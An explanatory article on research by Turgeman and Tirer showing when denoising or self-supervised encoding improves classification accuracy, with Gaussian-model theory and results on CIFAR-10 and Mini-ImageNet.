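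Unlabelled examples do not always help. Lelarge and Miolane found a threshold at S = 1 when there are as many examples as dimensions. Below it, unlabelled examples alone give no useful information about the direction, and adding them to labelled examples barely helps. Well above it, a method that uses no labels does nearly as well as one that uses all the labels, except that it cannot tell which cluster is which class. Combining the two kinds of example clearly beats using either alone only in a narrow range.

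### Where does the information enter?

All this is consistent with the data processing inequality, provided that the inequality's input variable includes everything the classifier's decision depends on. Let X be a new input, Y its class, D the labelled training examples and U the unlabelled ones. The projection is a function of U, much as a network's weights are a function of its training data. The decision therefore depends on X, D and U, and it can contain at most I(X,D,U;Y) bits of information about the class. Without the projection, the limit is I(X,D;Y), which can be lower.

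These quantities describe an observer who does not know μ. The usual limit, I(X;Y), is calculated with μ known, so it cannot measure how the projection helps a learner.

A trained denoiser or encoder likewise brings to each new example what it has learned from other images.

### Why well-separated classes can gain more

Turgeman and Tirer measure the gain from processing as the percentage reduction in error. For S = 1, d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the formula gives a gain of 3% with 10 examples per class, 10% with 100, about 15% with 500 and 3% with 10,000. The gain is small at both ends because with very few examples the classifier's error is close to chance whether or not the data is processed, and with very many it is already close to the minimum without processing.

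They prove that the peak of this curve rises with the separation of the classes:

| Separation S | Bayes error | Largest relative gain | Examples per class at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 23% | 10% | about 800 |
| 1 | 16% | 15% | about 500 |
| 2.25 | 7% | 25% | about 250 |

The values in the table come from their formula, again with d = 2,000 and k = 1,000. They call it counterintuitive that the projection helps more when the classes are well separated. When the classes overlap heavily, even a perfect classifier makes many mistakes, so there is less room for improvement. When they are far apart, nearly all the mistakes come from badly estimated centres, and the projection can prevent many of them.

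The order reverses when data is plentiful. With 10,000 training examples in total, the gain was around 6% for S = 0.56 and around 5% for S = 2.25. The gain was also larger when one class had only half or a quarter as many training examples as the other, although both classes were equally common in the test data.

### Denoising and encoding photographs

Turgeman and Tirer then looked for the same patterns in deep networks. In the first experiment, they added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a ResNet18 classifier on them, with and without denoising them first. The denoiser was a separate network trained on 15,000 other images without their labels. The training and test images had the same level of noise, so the denoiser was not correcting a mismatch between them.

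The second experiment used Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers trained an encoder from scratch on all the noisy images using DINOv2, a self-supervised method that doesn't use labels. The encoder turned each image into a vector of 256 numbers, and they trained a small network to classify these vectors. For comparison, they trained a ResNet50 to classify the noisy images directly.

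The results at the lower of two noise levels included:

| Processing | Labelled images | Error without it | Error with it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 11.0% |
| | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 17.6% |
| | 10,000 | 46.2% | 42.4% | 8.1% |
| | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 5.4% |
| Encoding, Mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% | 39.2% |
| | 10,000 | 74.6% | 45.0% | 39.6% |
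| | 30,000 | 49.9% | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% | 8.6% |

Processing lowered the error at every sample size and both noise levels. As in the theory, the largest gain was higher when the images were less noisy. For denoising, it was 17.6% at the lower noise level and 14.1% at the higher one. For encoding, it was 39.6% at the lower level and 28.7% at the higher one.

The experiments gave weaker support to other predictions. The theory predicts that the gain rises and then falls as the number of training examples grows, and the denoising results show this fairly clearly. With encoding, the gains at 5,000 and 10,000 images were too close to tell apart, and at the higher noise level the largest gain came at the smallest sample tested. The Gaussian model also predicts that the gain peaks at fewer examples when the classes are better separated. With denoising, the peak came at 5,000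 images with less noise and 3,000 with more, which is the opposite of the predicted order, but the measurements are too coarse for this to count for much.

The denoiser had been trained on clean images, which the classifier never saw. To check whether the gain depended on those images, Turgeman and Tirer also trained a denoiser on noisy images alone, using a statistical estimate of its error that doesn't require clean originals. The results were similar.

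Denoising did not reduce the error to its level on clean images. The same type of classifier had an error of about 10% when trained and tested on clean CIFAR-10 images, and at best 33.8% on denoised ones. Such a gap would be expected if the noise had destroyed information about the labels, since no denoiser could restore it.

Encoding gave much larger gains than denoising, and a further test with encoded CIFAR-10 images showed the same. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that encoding may be better than denoising for classification, but not for tasks such as object detection, which may depend on where things are in the image. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the encoder also differs from the ResNet in architecture and training method, and either difference could account for part of the improvement.

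### When processing starts to hurt

The projection in the Gaussian model never increases the error, because it keeps everything relevant to the class. Real denoisers and encoders are not guaranteed to do this. Suppose a projection from 2,000 dimensions to 100 misses part of the direction of μ and lowers S from 1 to 0.8. With 100 examples per class, the formula gives an error of 24%, compared with 38% for raw data. With 10,000 examples per class, it gives 18.6%, compared with 17.0% for raw data, because the lost information now raises the error more than the reduction in dimensions lowers it.

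In the encoding experiment, the classifier trained on noisy images may have been catching up with the one trained on encoded images. When the number of labelled images rose from 40,000 to 50,000, the error fell by 4.9 percentage points with noisy images and by 1.4 points with encoded images. If both trends continued, the two classifiers would have the same error at around 60,000 images, but the experiment stopped at 50,000.

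The theorems cover only linear processing and two classes with normally distributed noise that is equal in every direction. Denoising networks are nonlinear, and photographs do not form two Gaussian clusters, so the experiments show similar trends but do not confirm that the same mechanism produces them. Turgeman and Tirer leave nonlinear processing, tasks other than classification, and the choice of the best processing for a given task to future work.
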